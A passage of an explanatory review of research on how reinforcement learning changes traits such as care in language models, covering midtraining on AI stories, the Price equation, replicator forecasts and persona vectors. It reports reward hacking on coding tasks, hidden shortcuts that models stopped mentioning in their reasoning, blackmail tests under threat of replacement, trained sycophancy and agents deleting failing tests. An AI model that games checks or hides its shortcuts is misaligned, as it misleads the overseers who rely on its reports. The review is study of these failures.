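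All four models then went through the same fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model given good stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary one. The effect of the good stories survived post-training, but this did not include a reinforcement learning stage. The model given bad stories chose the misaligned action more often than the ordinary one before post-training and less often afterwards, possibly because early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for later training to target.

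OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested whether such effects survive training for reasoning. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens), a second on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. The researchers left out safety training because it could have made the documents' effect harder to measure.

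On the questions from the earlier study, the model given good stories ended with the highest score, the model given no stories came second, and the model given bad stories came last, as expected. All three scored much higher than the models in the earlier study, and the gaps between them were smaller. During reinforcement learning, the scores of the models given good stories or none held steady or fell slightly, while the score of the model given bad stories rose at first and then fell.

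The order did not hold on tests that were less like the documents. Seven of these tests were conversational, including tests for deception in contexts taken from real ChatGPT traffic, blackmail under threat of replacement, and advice that might harm people. On most of the seven, the model given good stories and the model given bad stories did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the model given neither. In tests where the models acted as agents, such as coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

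One of the conversational tests comes close to measuring care. Its prompts cover twelve areas of life, including health, education and law, and describe hard trade-offs or situations with delayed consequences. The rubric scores concern about long-term outcomes, respect for people's ability to choose for themselves, and reasoning that considers others. Scores on this test rose during reinforcement learning, as they did on every conversational test except blackmail. The model given stories about bad AIs scored higher than the one given stories about good AIs, and both scored well above the model given no stories.

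OpenAI tentatively suggests that this reversal happens because stories of misbehaviour make such failures more salient, so the model later learns good behaviour more efficiently. It also says the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests rather than better behaved. Each condition had only one training run, so the difference between good and bad stories may simply be chance variation between random seeds.

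The general rise in these scores is harder to attribute to chance, because it appeared in most of the tests. It counts against the simple prediction that rewarding outcomes reduces concern for people. But the models reasoned before answering, and reinforcement learning had trained them to reason well. A model that has become better at working through consequences will mention more of the long-term effects that score well on the rubric, whether or not they influence its actions more. The agent tests, in which a model has to act, showed no consistent trend.

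The two studies partly agree, since OpenAI found the same kind of effect when it used the same kind of questions. Tice and colleagues used about sixteen times as many tokens of invented text, which could account for some of the difference in the size of the effect. When the documents were added probably matters less, since Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from adding them only in the last tenth of base-model training. The results differ mainly in how far the effect spreads. A tendency that shows up in multiple-choice questions about fictional AIs but disappears in conversation and agentic work looks more like a learned answer to one type of question than a trait.

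### When the reward favours cheating

None of the studies so far deliberately rewarded bad conduct during reinforcement learning, but MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came close in 2025. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those cheats worked. Across checkpoints, its scores on unrelated tests of misalignment stayed low until it began to cheat regularly, then rose sharply. After further training on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in some agentic tasks.

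When the training prompts described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear. An innocent explanation also limited the spread of misbehaviour in the models trained on insecure code. This pattern fits Marks and colleagues' persona account.

Training can also change whether a model admits what it is doing. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Tracking only the admitted shortcuts would have made the model look more honest when it had become less candid.

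Rewards can strengthen good behaviour too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded beneficial conduct in realistic situations and found improvements on alignment tests outside the training data. Jiao and colleagues had found that rewarding defection in a game led to selfishness elsewhere. Together, these experiments suggest that fine-tuning does not permanently fix a model's tendencies.

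Companies could add a lot to this evidence because they save many checkpoints during training, but testing a checkpoint doesn't always produce a usable comparison. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's system card, the safety report published with a model, on a check for deliberate underperformance. Anthropic drew 1,000 test transcripts from a pool that included two partly trained checkpoints and the finished model. Pooling is a sensible way to look for a rare problem, but only separate scores for each checkpoint would show when the problem appeared or whether it went away.

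### How far can runs from the same model diverge?

Reinforcement learning can produce very different characters from the same starting model and prompts. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, with GRPO for 600 steps. Most of the 2,400 prompts were about the model itself, such as whether it had feelings. After each answer, the model gave itself a reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria. Zhong ran this 60 times, simply asking the model to grade the answer in half the runs and telling it in the other half that it could use the reward to shape itself.

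All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. One model said it loved the universe, another became a Party loyalist, and another wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. One learned to say that its own answer deserved full marks. The original model always identified itself as Qwen and denied having feelings. After training, many checkpoints claimed to have feelings or to be conscious, though some of these models had come to answer yes to almost any question.

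Zhong calls this a toy project, and the reward was very loose. A small chance preference for one style of answer could earn a higher rating, become more common, and so reinforce itself. The standards in a test suite for code stay the same as the model changes, so we should expect runs with verifiable rewards to diverge less, at least in anything that affects whether the code passes.

However, a more definite reward doesn't always produce similar results across runs. *What am I, if not an AI?* describes an experiment that rewarded two chat models for not identifying themselves as language models, without specifying a replacement identity. A Mistral model took on the character of a Catholic American woman in most runs. A Llama model took on a wider range of characters, mostly working-class and from rural America. Both models received the same reward, so the range of characters must also depend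 on which ones the starting model produces most readily.

A single run may therefore be a poor guide to whether a trait such as concern for users survives. If the code-only reward puts almost no pressure on how the agent treats a distressed user, the agent may become warmer with one seed and colder with another. The average over many runs could stay flat while individual models lose the trait. Zhong's design, which tested each run every 50 steps on 62 held-out prompts, would show this. Repeating it with a large model would be expensive, but a developer could start a few short runs from the same checkpoint with different seeds and see how quickly their behavior diverges.

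### Does fine-tuning or reinforcement learning decide?

In the synthetic preference experiment by Bhatia and colleagues, DPO left the opinions set by fine-tuning mostly in place when it used the standard datasets, but changed them substantially when the replies being compared disagreed about those opinions. Whether a trait survives therefore depends heavily on whether the reward distinguishes replies that show it from replies that don't. The strength of the drift penalty also matters, since PPO did not shift the same model's opinions even with that distinction.

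Most of the evidence fits this account. Coding tasks that a model can pass by cheating favour a model willing to cheat, and the model in MacDiarmid's study became more misaligned as it learned to cheat. Ordinary preference data doesn't favour one view of immigration over another, and those views moved little. The account doesn't predict the result of OpenAI's study, in which most of the conversational scores improved even though the mathematics and coding rewards had no direct connection with blackmail or deception. Better reasoning might have caused the improvement, or the rewarded solutions might have suggested a more careful character, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

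The Gemini result is hard to explain. A production model goes through a great deal of reinforcement learning, some of it probably on tasks where cheating could earn reward, yet the model cheated about as often as the version with fine-tuning alone. Google's graders may have caught most of the cheating and so rarely rewarded it. Or the example replies may have come from models that had already been through similar training. Reinforcement learning may also have changed the model's behavior in situations the tests did not cover.

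*RL creates split personas* argues for this last possibility without new experiments. A model might learn to succeed by any means in complex coding tasks, yet keep the good behavior it learned in alignment training when in ordinary conversation. The model that stayed well-behaved in chat after learning to cheat on code is consistent with this explanation. Gemini fits it less well because its tests included a coding task with an opportunity to cheat, though one task covers few of the situations an agent meets.

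The amount of reinforcement learning is harder to compare across these studies. Bhatia and colleagues made three passes over modest datasets. OpenAI imitated its production training, and Google tested finished products, but neither measures the amount of training in a way that can be compared across studies. More training also doesn't seem to affect every model in the same way. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat a test for reward-seeking that OpenAI and Apollo Research had run on checkpoints of o3, and did not find the effect in Olmo 3. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes directly measuring the training pressures on a trait, which may be a better basis for comparison than counting steps.

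On present evidence, the agent that consoles the thesis writer would probably keep doing so through reinforcement learning on coding problems, if those problems contain no upset users and consoling replies earn the same reward as curt ones. The trait seems less likely to survive if the reward penalises every extra sentence, or if the agent can pass by deleting the failing tests. In the latter case, the agent could still do well on a test of consolation in chat, and trouble might first appear in what it does with the user's files.

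## How can a change in a trait be traced to the reward?

If a trait's survival depends on whether replies that show it earn different rewards from replies that don't, researchers need a way to measure that difference in a real training run. Biologists have a similar problem when the average of a characteristic changes between generations and they want to know how much selection contributed. George Price published an equation for this in 1970, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for a language model in training.

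### The Price equation

In this version, replies take the place of animals. Each reply the model could write to a given prompt has a trait score s, say 1 if it is warm and 0 if it is cold. Its ratio w is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before, so a reply with w = 1.1 has become 10% more likely. The trait level T is the average of s across the fixed test prompts.

After the step, each reply counts towards the average in proportion to its old probability multiplied by w. Its score may also have changed, by an amount Δs. Writing E for an average over the old checkpoint's replies, the new trait level is:

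T_new = E[w(s + Δs)] = E[ws] + E[wΔs]

The old level was E[s]. Because the probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the step, w averages exactly 1, so E[ws] − E[s] is the same as E[ws] − E[w]E[s]. That is the definition of the covariance between w and s. The change in the trait level is therefore:

ΔT = Cov(w, s) + E[wΔs]

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when replies that show the trait gained probability relative to replies that don't. E[wΔs] is the transmission term, which measures changes in the replies' own scores.

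Suppose half of an agent's replies are warm, and a training step gives warm replies a w of 1.1 and cold replies 0.9. Then E[ws] is 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55, and the covariance is 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05. No scores have changed, so the trait level rises by the covariance, from 50% to 55%. The earlier example from *PerMix-RLVR* works the same way, with w at about 0.89 for warm replies and 1.11 for curt ones. The Price equation doesn't need that paper's assumption that training reaches an optimum, because w comes from what the model actually did.

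The transmission term is zero for any trait scored from text alone. A warm message, for example, gets the same warmth score whichever checkpoint wrote it. This assumes that the scoring stays fixed. If a researcher recalibrates the judge between two checkpoints, the transmission term includes any resulting difference in the scores.

Scores read from a model's activations, however, can change even when the model's behavior does not. Suppose training leaves the probability of every reply unchanged but alters how the model represents warmth, so that a warm reply that scored 1.0 along some internal direction now scores 0.8. The selection term is zero and the transmission term is 0.5 × −0.2, or −0.1, so the average score falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

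Because the prompts are fixed, w averages 1 on each prompt separately, so selection can only act on prompts where the model's replies differ. If the agent consoles the thesis writer in almost every reply, there are almost no cold replies for training to favour. Two agents with the same average warmth can therefore differ in how much selection can change them. Selection can act on every prompt if the agent is warm in 80% of its replies to each one, but it can barely act if the agent is always warm on 80% of prompts and never warm on the rest.

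### Traits that hitchhike on the reward

A trait can spread without being rewarded itself if it tends to occur in replies that score well. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. They compare it to what happened when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone in 1959. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears and piebald coats. A coding agent might become warmer in the same way if the attempts in which it read the user's message most carefully were both the kindest and the most likely to pass.

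The researchers first built a toy version in which they could calculate everything exactly. A policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to replies, chose among 16 possible replies to each of 512 prompts. Each reply had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward. Each also either had or lacked a trait, which they made more common among good replies in some versions and among bad replies in others. The reward never depended on the trait itself. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait spread when it was more common among good replies and declined when it was more common among bad ones. If no reply had the trait to begin with, its frequency did not change.

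The sum of the selection terms matched the trait's actual course, as it must when scores are fixed, because the covariance is then algebraically equal to the new trait level minus the old one. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), which uses the equation in a more general theory of selection, calls it an accounting correspondence rather than an independent law of how populations evolve. Experiments can't confirm or refute the equation, but they can test whether a sample of replies gives a usable estimate, which is needed because nobody can list every reply a language model might write. In the toy version, sampling at least 64 replies per update kept the final error to about half a percentage point.

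The more realistic test used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small chat model, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions with four options. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In five conditions, the prompt included a suggestion from a user, such as "My guess is B," which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. A sixth condition had no suggestion. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates.

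To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave the model 512 other questions, each in two versions that differed only in which wrong answer the user suggested. They recorded how often the model chose a wrong answer when the user suggested it, and subtracted how often it chose that same answer when the user suggested the other wrong one. The score is 0 if the suggestion has no effect and 1 if the model always follows it. By the end of training, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. The effect was close to zero for models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions.

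The researchers computed the Price estimate from replies sampled before each update. They calculated how likely the updated model was to write the same replies, then added up the resulting covariances. By the end of training, this total was within 0.033 of the directly measured change in every condition.

The comparison between conditions provides the evidence that the training set-up caused the sycophancy, because the arithmetic questions were identical and only the suggestions differed. The equation doesn't provide that evidence. In a single run, w reflects everything that changed the model's probabilities, including chance and any drift penalty, so a positive covariance doesn't by itself show that the reward was responsible.

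Sycophancy in this experiment is also less of a by-product than the foxes' ears. Always copying a suggestion that is right half the time earns twice as much reward as guessing among four options. The model had at most 16 tokens for its answer, which left little room to work out the sum, so copying was a good strategy. The covariance between a trait and reward would be positive whether the trait itself earned reward or merely accompanied something that did.

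Biologists can test whether a trait is selected directly, or only accompanies one that is, by changing that trait alone. In 1982, Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to the tails of male widowbirds. Those males had more success with females, which showed that the long tails themselves were attractive. The equivalent test for a coding agent would be to add a consoling sentence to some replies, delete it from others and run the grader again. If the scores don't change, the warmth itself wasn't increasing the reward.

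The sampled estimate also worked for internal features. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems for 20 updates and followed 15 features identified by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable components. They trained only the layers above the one they were reading, so the same text always gave the same reading and the transmission term was zero. The estimated and measured changes from one update to the next correlated at 0.98. The researchers acknowledge that freezing the lower layers would often be impractical in a real run.

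Long replies could be a bigger obstacle. If an update makes every token 1% more likely, w is about 1.17 for a 16-token reply but about 145 for a 500-token reply. A few replies can then dominate the average and make the estimate very noisy. Soubki and colleagues limited this problem by comparing neighbouring checkpoints, and in the sycophancy runs they saved one after every update. A developer who saved checkpoints only every few hundred updates would probably do better to measure the trait level directly at each one.

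### Forecasting a change from the SFT checkpoint

The Price equation requires both the old and new checkpoints, so it can explain a change only after it has happened. Reflection AI instead tried to forecast changes from the SFT checkpoint. The company found this checkpoint informative about a model's later behaviour, which fits the Gemini comparison. But it also found that reinforcement learning could dramatically change how common a behaviour was.

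Its forecasts use a relative of the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how types in a population spread when they do better than average. Some learning rules behave in the same way. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a 1997 theorem by Börgers and Sarin, in which a simple rule called Cross learning approaches the replicator equation over any fixed period as its steps become very small. Reflection's version for GRPO is:

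dL/dt ≈ 2κη g π(1 − π)

- π is the share of replies that show the behaviour.
- L is the log-odds of the behaviour, ln(π/(1 − π)), which is 0 when π is 50% and negative below that.
- t is time, counted in training batches.
- g is the behaviour's selective advantage, meaning how much more reward replies with the behaviour earn than replies without it, in standard deviations of reward within a group.
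- κη is a single constant for how strongly the training recipe moves the model in each batch.

The equation follows from how GRPO scores replies. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, so the resulting advantages sum to zero. If replies with the behaviour score g higher on average than the others, their average advantage is (1 − π)g, and that of the other replies is −πg. Training changes the log-weight of each kind of reply in proportion to how often it occurs and its average advantage. Replies with the behaviour therefore gain κη × π × (1 − π)g in log-weight per batch and the others lose the same amount, so the gap between them grows by twice that.

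Suppose, for illustration, that κη is 0.01, g is −0.5, and the agent initially consoles the user in half its replies. Consoling replies then score a quarter of a standard deviation below the group's average, and the others a quarter above. The log-odds of consoling fall by 0.0025 in the first batch, which is too little to notice. But the agent consoles the user in about 25% of its replies after 500 batches, about 13% after 1,000, and about 6% after 2,000. The decline slows because consoling replies become too rare to contribute much to the updates.

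In the textbook replicator equation with two types, the log-odds change at a steady rate. The extra factor of π(1 − π) in Reflection's version makes starting prevalence matter far more. With g at +0.5, a behaviour that starts at 50% reaches about 87% in 1,000 batches, while one that starts at 1% reaches only 1.1% and needs nearly 11,000 batches to get to 50%. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, calls this kind of pattern "rich-get-richer" in its own simulations.

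When Reflection AI set out to train Beam to admit ignorance, the model rarely declined to answer, so the reward had almost nothing to strengthen. The company therefore first fine-tuned it on examples, about two-thirds of which were refusals to guess. A reward that favoured kindness would likewise have little to strengthen in a model that was rarely kind.

To make a forecast, the company uses a few dozen groups of scored replies to measure π and g at the start of reinforcement learning. It fits κη on one completed run and reuses that value for other runs. Behaviours with positive g should become more common, those with negative g should become less common, and those with g near zero should stay about as common as they were after fine-tuning.

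The largest test examined a companion equation for the reward itself, dR/dt = κησ_R, where R is the average reward and σ_R is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. According to this equation, a model should improve faster when its attempts at the same task differ more in quality. Across 318 runs, the forecast gains for each part of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. The correlation was 0.46 for a simpler predictor, the pass@k ceiling, which is the score the starting model would get if it could keep the best of k attempts. The ceiling indicates how much room the model has to improve, but not how quickly it will improve during training.

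That is good evidence for the learning constant and the general approach, but it concerns rewards rather than traits. For behaviours, Reflection reports that it used the equation, with the same constant, to forecast correctly whether a misbehaviour would spread or decline under different reward functions. The company used such forecasts to choose filters and reward changes that would reduce habits like unnecessary formatting. Predicting the direction of a change is useful to a developer, but it is much easier than predicting how common a trait will be at the end of training.

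Two problems limit the forecasts for a trait like concern. The first is that g may not stay constant. In Soubki and colleagues' experiment on internal features, features that initially correlated with correct answers generally rose, and those that correlated with wrong answers generally fell. Both levelled off after three to five updates while accuracy kept improving, so the initial correlation predicted the direction of the change but not its later course.

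The other problem is that a small g is hard to measure but still matters. If a researcher scores 40 groups of eight replies, half of them consoling, the standard error on g is about 0.11, so a true value of −0.05 would be indistinguishable from zero. But the effect in the equation depends only on the product of g and time. A g of −0.05 over 10,000 batches therefore has the same effect as −0.5 over 1,000, and the consoling replies again fall to 13%. A trait that looks neutral in a pilot test could still weaken over a long run.

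### Habits that no reward covers

A habit can change even when no part of the reward concerns it, so g is not necessarily zero in such cases. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) report an example in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. Their company, Gnani.AI, adapted an open model from Nvidia to eight Indian languages and then trained it by reinforcement learning on four kinds of automatically checked task. The model improved at mathematics, science and following instructions. In a separate test, it had to find answers in passages written in Indian languages and reply in the same language. It answered 8.7% of these questions in English before reinforcement learning and 91.7% afterwards.

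The researchers attribute the change to rewards that did not require an answer in the requested language. This explains why training did not preserve the convention of answering in that language, but not why the model switched to English. Replies in English may have scored better on the mathematics and science tasks. If so, the preference for English hitchhiked on those tasks and carried over to the reading test. In that case, g would have been far from zero on the training tasks, and a researcher who looked for a reward only on the reading questions would have missed it.

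The model's default behavior seems to have changed, while its ability to read the passages seems largely intact. Accuracy roughly doubled among the answers it still gave in the right script. The researchers point out that these may have been the easier questions, so the doubling doesn't show that the model's reading improved, but it does make a general loss of ability unlikely.

In a separate, unreleased run from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, Raj and colleagues added a reward for using the right language on Indian-language tasks, which restored the convention. Compared with the model they started from, the unreleased version gained 14.6 points on a set of Indian-language tests but lost 5.4 points on English tests. The released version gained 5.2 points and lost 1.7.

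Reflection AI trained its model Beam on some tasks that rewarded asking questions, because a simulated user had left out necessary details. The habit spread to ordinary conversation, where Beam began asking unnecessary questions. The company then added two graders to the conversational reward. One penalised padding, such as needless follow-up questions, and the other penalised replies that asked for clarification instead of answering. After this change, Beam asked unnecessary questions less often.

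Both cases weaken the prediction that an agent will go on consoling upset users if none appear in its coding problems. If terse replies pass slightly more often on those problems, the model may become terse there and then be terse with the thesis writer as well. The Price equation, applied to messages from distressed users, would include this change because w includes changes that carry over from other prompts. A g measured on the same messages would miss it because none of them appeared in training.

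When an unwanted trait is spreading, Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty proportional to the trait score from the reward. Reflection did something similar with the follow-up questions. This approach works only as well as the scorer does, as Google's accidental penalty on openly discussed shortcuts showed.

### Separating the training pressures

Even an accurate selection term gives only the combined effect of the reward's components. A coding agent's reward might combine test results, a length penalty and a preference judge's score. Suppose consoling replies pass the tests as often as other replies, but on average lose 0.05 points more to the length penalty and gain 0.02 more from the judge. The net effect is −0.03, so consolation declines. A developer who saw only the decline might blame the coding tasks, even though removing the length penalty would be enough to reverse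 it.

In December 2026, Apollo Research, working with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team tested it across reinforcement learning pipelines and models. The Price equation divides a change in a trait into selection and transmission, which shows whether replies with the trait became more likely. Trait Selection Decomposition is meant to explain why, by identifying the pressures responsible. The team hopes that developers can then address the source of a misaligned trait, and that measurements will help settle arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

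### Two motives for the same reply

This accounting covers only behaviour, so it can show why consoling replies became more or less common but not the model's motive for writing them. Two agents could give the thesis writer the same replies with the same probabilities, one out of concern and the other because it expects a grader to like them. If training changes those probabilities equally, then s, w, π and g are the same for both agents, so the equations give the same results.

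Training might still strengthen different motivations in the two agents. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes a framework in which rewarding a behaviour makes the model better at it and also reinforces the motivation behind it, at the expense of other motivations the model could have acted on. Both effects then spread to similar tasks. On this view, rewarding consolation would make the first agent more caring and the second more attentive to graders.

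The framework comes from *Physics of RL*, a toy model of when reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking. A motivation that applies to many kinds of task can benefit from training on all of them, if what the language model learns on one task transfers to the others. Concern for users helps mainly on tasks that involve users, whereas thinking about what the grader rewards could help on almost any task. A motivation may also become dominant because its results improve faster. For example, a language model that reasons explicitly about reward might do badly at first but find better strategies sooner.

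An agent could therefore shift from consoling users out of concern to consoling them for reward while its trait level stayed the same and its selection term stayed at zero. The Price equation would provide evidence about motive only if the researcher calculated it on prompts where consoling the user is likely to reduce the agent's reward.

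## What can be read from the model's internal activations?

Agents that console users from different motives might still differ in their activations, the numbers a network computes while it reads and writes. Activations can also help answer an easier question, whether a model that has stopped consoling users is still able to.

A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the list. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Many properties of a text correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these lists. For example, the ruder a text is, the further its activations tend to lie in one direction. Persona vectors are directions of this kind.

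### Building a persona vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 for post-trained models, which act out a trait when a system prompt tells them to. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave them text to continue. For impoliteness, one passage describes a character called Alex who has no patience for social niceties, and its counterpart describes an Alex who is warm, patient and attentive. Each passage then introduces a situation, such as someone asking Alex to explain something basic again, and the model writes what happens next.

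The researchers combined 20 situations with five pairs of descriptions for each trait. GPT-4.1-mini scored every continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discarded any that were garbled or did not show the intended character. Two people who checked GPT-4.1-mini's judgments agreed with them 91% of the time, though they were comparing clear examples of a trait with clear counterexamples.

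Next, the researchers ran the remaining continuations through the model, recorded the activations at one middle layer, and averaged them over the tokens of each continuation and then over each set. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Here h̄⁺ is the average activation for continuations that show the trait, and h̄⁻ is the average for their opposites. Whatever the two sets share, such as subject matter, largely cancels. The vector contains the trait and anything else that tends to go with it.

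To steer the model, the researchers add the vector to the activations h at that layer while the model writes:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length, ‖v‖, leaves only its direction. μ is the average length of the model's activations at that layer, and c sets the strength. Because activation lengths change greatly during pretraining, scaling by μ keeps c comparable across checkpoints. For most traits c was 0.5, so the added vector was half as long as a typical activation.

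Suppose activations had only two numbers, and averaged (5, 1) over consoling replies and (2, 5) over indifferent ones. The persona vector would be their difference, (3, −4), which has length 5 and direction (0.6, −0.8). A new reply with activations of (4, 2) lies 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.8 along that direction. The average consoling reply lies at 2.2 and the average indifferent one at −2.8. With μ at 5 and c at 0.5, steering adds (1.5, −2) to the new reply's activations, which moves them to (5.5, 0). They then lie 3.3 along the direction, further than the average consoling reply.

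### Projection, steering and similarity

A claim that a persona vector "survived" training could rest on any of three measurements, which researchers often run together.

Projection measures how far the model's ordinary replies lie along the vector, as in the value of 0.8 above. It is calculated as a·v/‖v‖, where a is a reply's average activation and v is the vector. Projection is the reading closest to default behaviour because it involves no intervention in the model. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) compares it with a judge's trait rating and the model's choices, such as how much money it shares with another player, which shows any disagreement among the three.

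The steering effect is the model's trait score with the vector added minus its score without it. It shows that the model can still produce the behaviour and that the direction influences that behaviour.

Cosine similarity compares vectors from two checkpoints without looking at behaviour at all:

cos(v₁, v₂) = v₁·v₂ / (‖v₁‖‖v₂‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In a space of about 4,000 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine similarity within 0.03 of zero.

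Even for a single model, the direction that best detects a property is usually not the one that best changes it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment. The range ran from the difference of averages described above to a direction adjusted to ignore variation among texts of the same kind, which separates the two kinds more cleanly. They set the strength of each direction so that all disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. Across three models and ten layers, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for detection in 59 of 60 cases. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) likewise found, for 50 behaviours, that the separation between the two sets of examples did not predict how well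 steering worked.

The steering effect is also a poor guide to default behaviour. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) built vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Empathy, patience and gentleness scored at least 70 out of 100 in both models without steering, and strong steering raised them by no more than 10 points on average. The largest gains were for traits such as hyperbole, which the models rarely showed without steering. If reinforcement learning made our coding agent colder, steering it towards concern might therefore have a larger effect than before, because the agent would show less concern to begin with.

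A trait may still be present even if its steering vector fails. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) explains that a model may represent a concept in a form that no single direction captures, so a vector computed as the difference between average activations does not steer it. The method is also fairly crude. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), the best vectors extracted from activations scored 0.21 out of 2 for steering a small model towards 500 concepts, compared with 0.87 for vectors trained for steering.

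Sometimes a researcher can't build the vector. Gpt-oss-20b refused to write the evil replies that Zeng and colleagues needed as examples. They instead took a vector from a version fine-tuned to put completing tasks above honesty and consent, and added it to the original model. The original's average evil score then reached 62 out of 100 at the most responsive layer.

### Persona vectors from pretraining to RLVR

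Moskvoretskii and colleagues built vectors for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) at 17 pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, from 4 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens. At each checkpoint, they steered the model on 20 new situations and generated ten continuations of each.

Usable trait vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, or 13 billion tokens. Before that, the model could not write coherent examples, so the representations may have formed earlier. By 21 billion tokens, a steered model wrote that Alex would deal with business competitors by killing them. Steering towards evil reached nearly its full effect very early, whereas humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. How often a model could act out a trait when prompted did not correspond to how well that trait's vector steered it.

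The directions kept changing, and the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. The early vectors still steered the fully post-trained model, though later ones generally had more effect.

To see what post-training does, the researchers added the pretraining vectors to the SFT, DPO and RLVR versions of Olmo 3. SFT weakened only the effect of the impoliteness vector, presumably because the example replies were polite. DPO weakened the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors, and RLVR reduced them only slightly further.

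The study describes the reductions as suppression of the personas, but it measured a reduction in the effect of steering. For evil, a lack of room for scores to rise can't explain this, since unsteered models score close to zero. The researchers attribute the reductions to preference data penalising harmful content, and they cite evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A model could therefore keep its representation of evil and become more likely to refuse to act on it. The researchers' explanation agrees with the earlier finding that training changes a tendency when the reward distinguishes replies that show it from replies that don't. The small change at the RLVR stage is weaker evidence, because it comes from one training run and DPO had already reduced the effects.

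Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training only changes the strength of traits set in pretraining. A behavioural study supports this more for DPO than for SFT. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's answers changed when the prompt described a person as, for example, more tolerant of risk. If training only changed the strength of these effects, multiplying them all by one number would predict the effects after training. In three model families, including Olmo 3, the error of this prediction for DPO was 22% to 31% of the error from assuming no change, while for SFT it was 63% to 97%. In Olmo 3, SFT strengthened most persona effects but weakened those of gender.

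The pretraining results largely held in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model whose first available checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining. Vectors from that checkpoint already worked, and most still steered the post-trained version, which showed less suppression than Olmo's. The exception was evil, where vectors extracted before 13 trillion of the model's 15 trillion pretraining tokens had almost no effect after post-training.

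A direction that survives reinforcement learning is therefore evidence that the model can express the trait, but not that it does so by default. For example, the evil vector can steer an assistant that hardly ever gives malicious advice unprompted.

### Is there a direction for care?

Care is not one of the four traits, but it appears in some of their opposites. The counterpart to the impolite Alex takes great care with people's feelings, and the counterpart to the evil Alex is devoted to human wellbeing. Reversing either vector might make a model kinder, but the study reported no test of this. Both vectors would also be wrong for the thesis writer's agent, which is more likely to become indifferent than rude or cruel. A vector for its concern should contrast replies that attend to the user's distress with civil replies that don't.

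Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, studied three parts of supportive empathy: acknowledging feelings, showing understanding of the situation, and asking questions that invite the person to say more. For each part, they built vectors in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 peer-support replies that showed that part and 100 that didn't. All three vectors steered in the intended direction at the same middle layer.

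The parts of empathy interfered with each other, though. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards asking questions raised its question-asking score by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered its score for acknowledging feelings by 0.23. In all three models, the vectors for questions and understanding pointed partly in opposite directions, with cosines of about −0.5. A single "empathy" vector would mix these parts, so its projection could stay the same while an agent went from consoling users to asking them questions.

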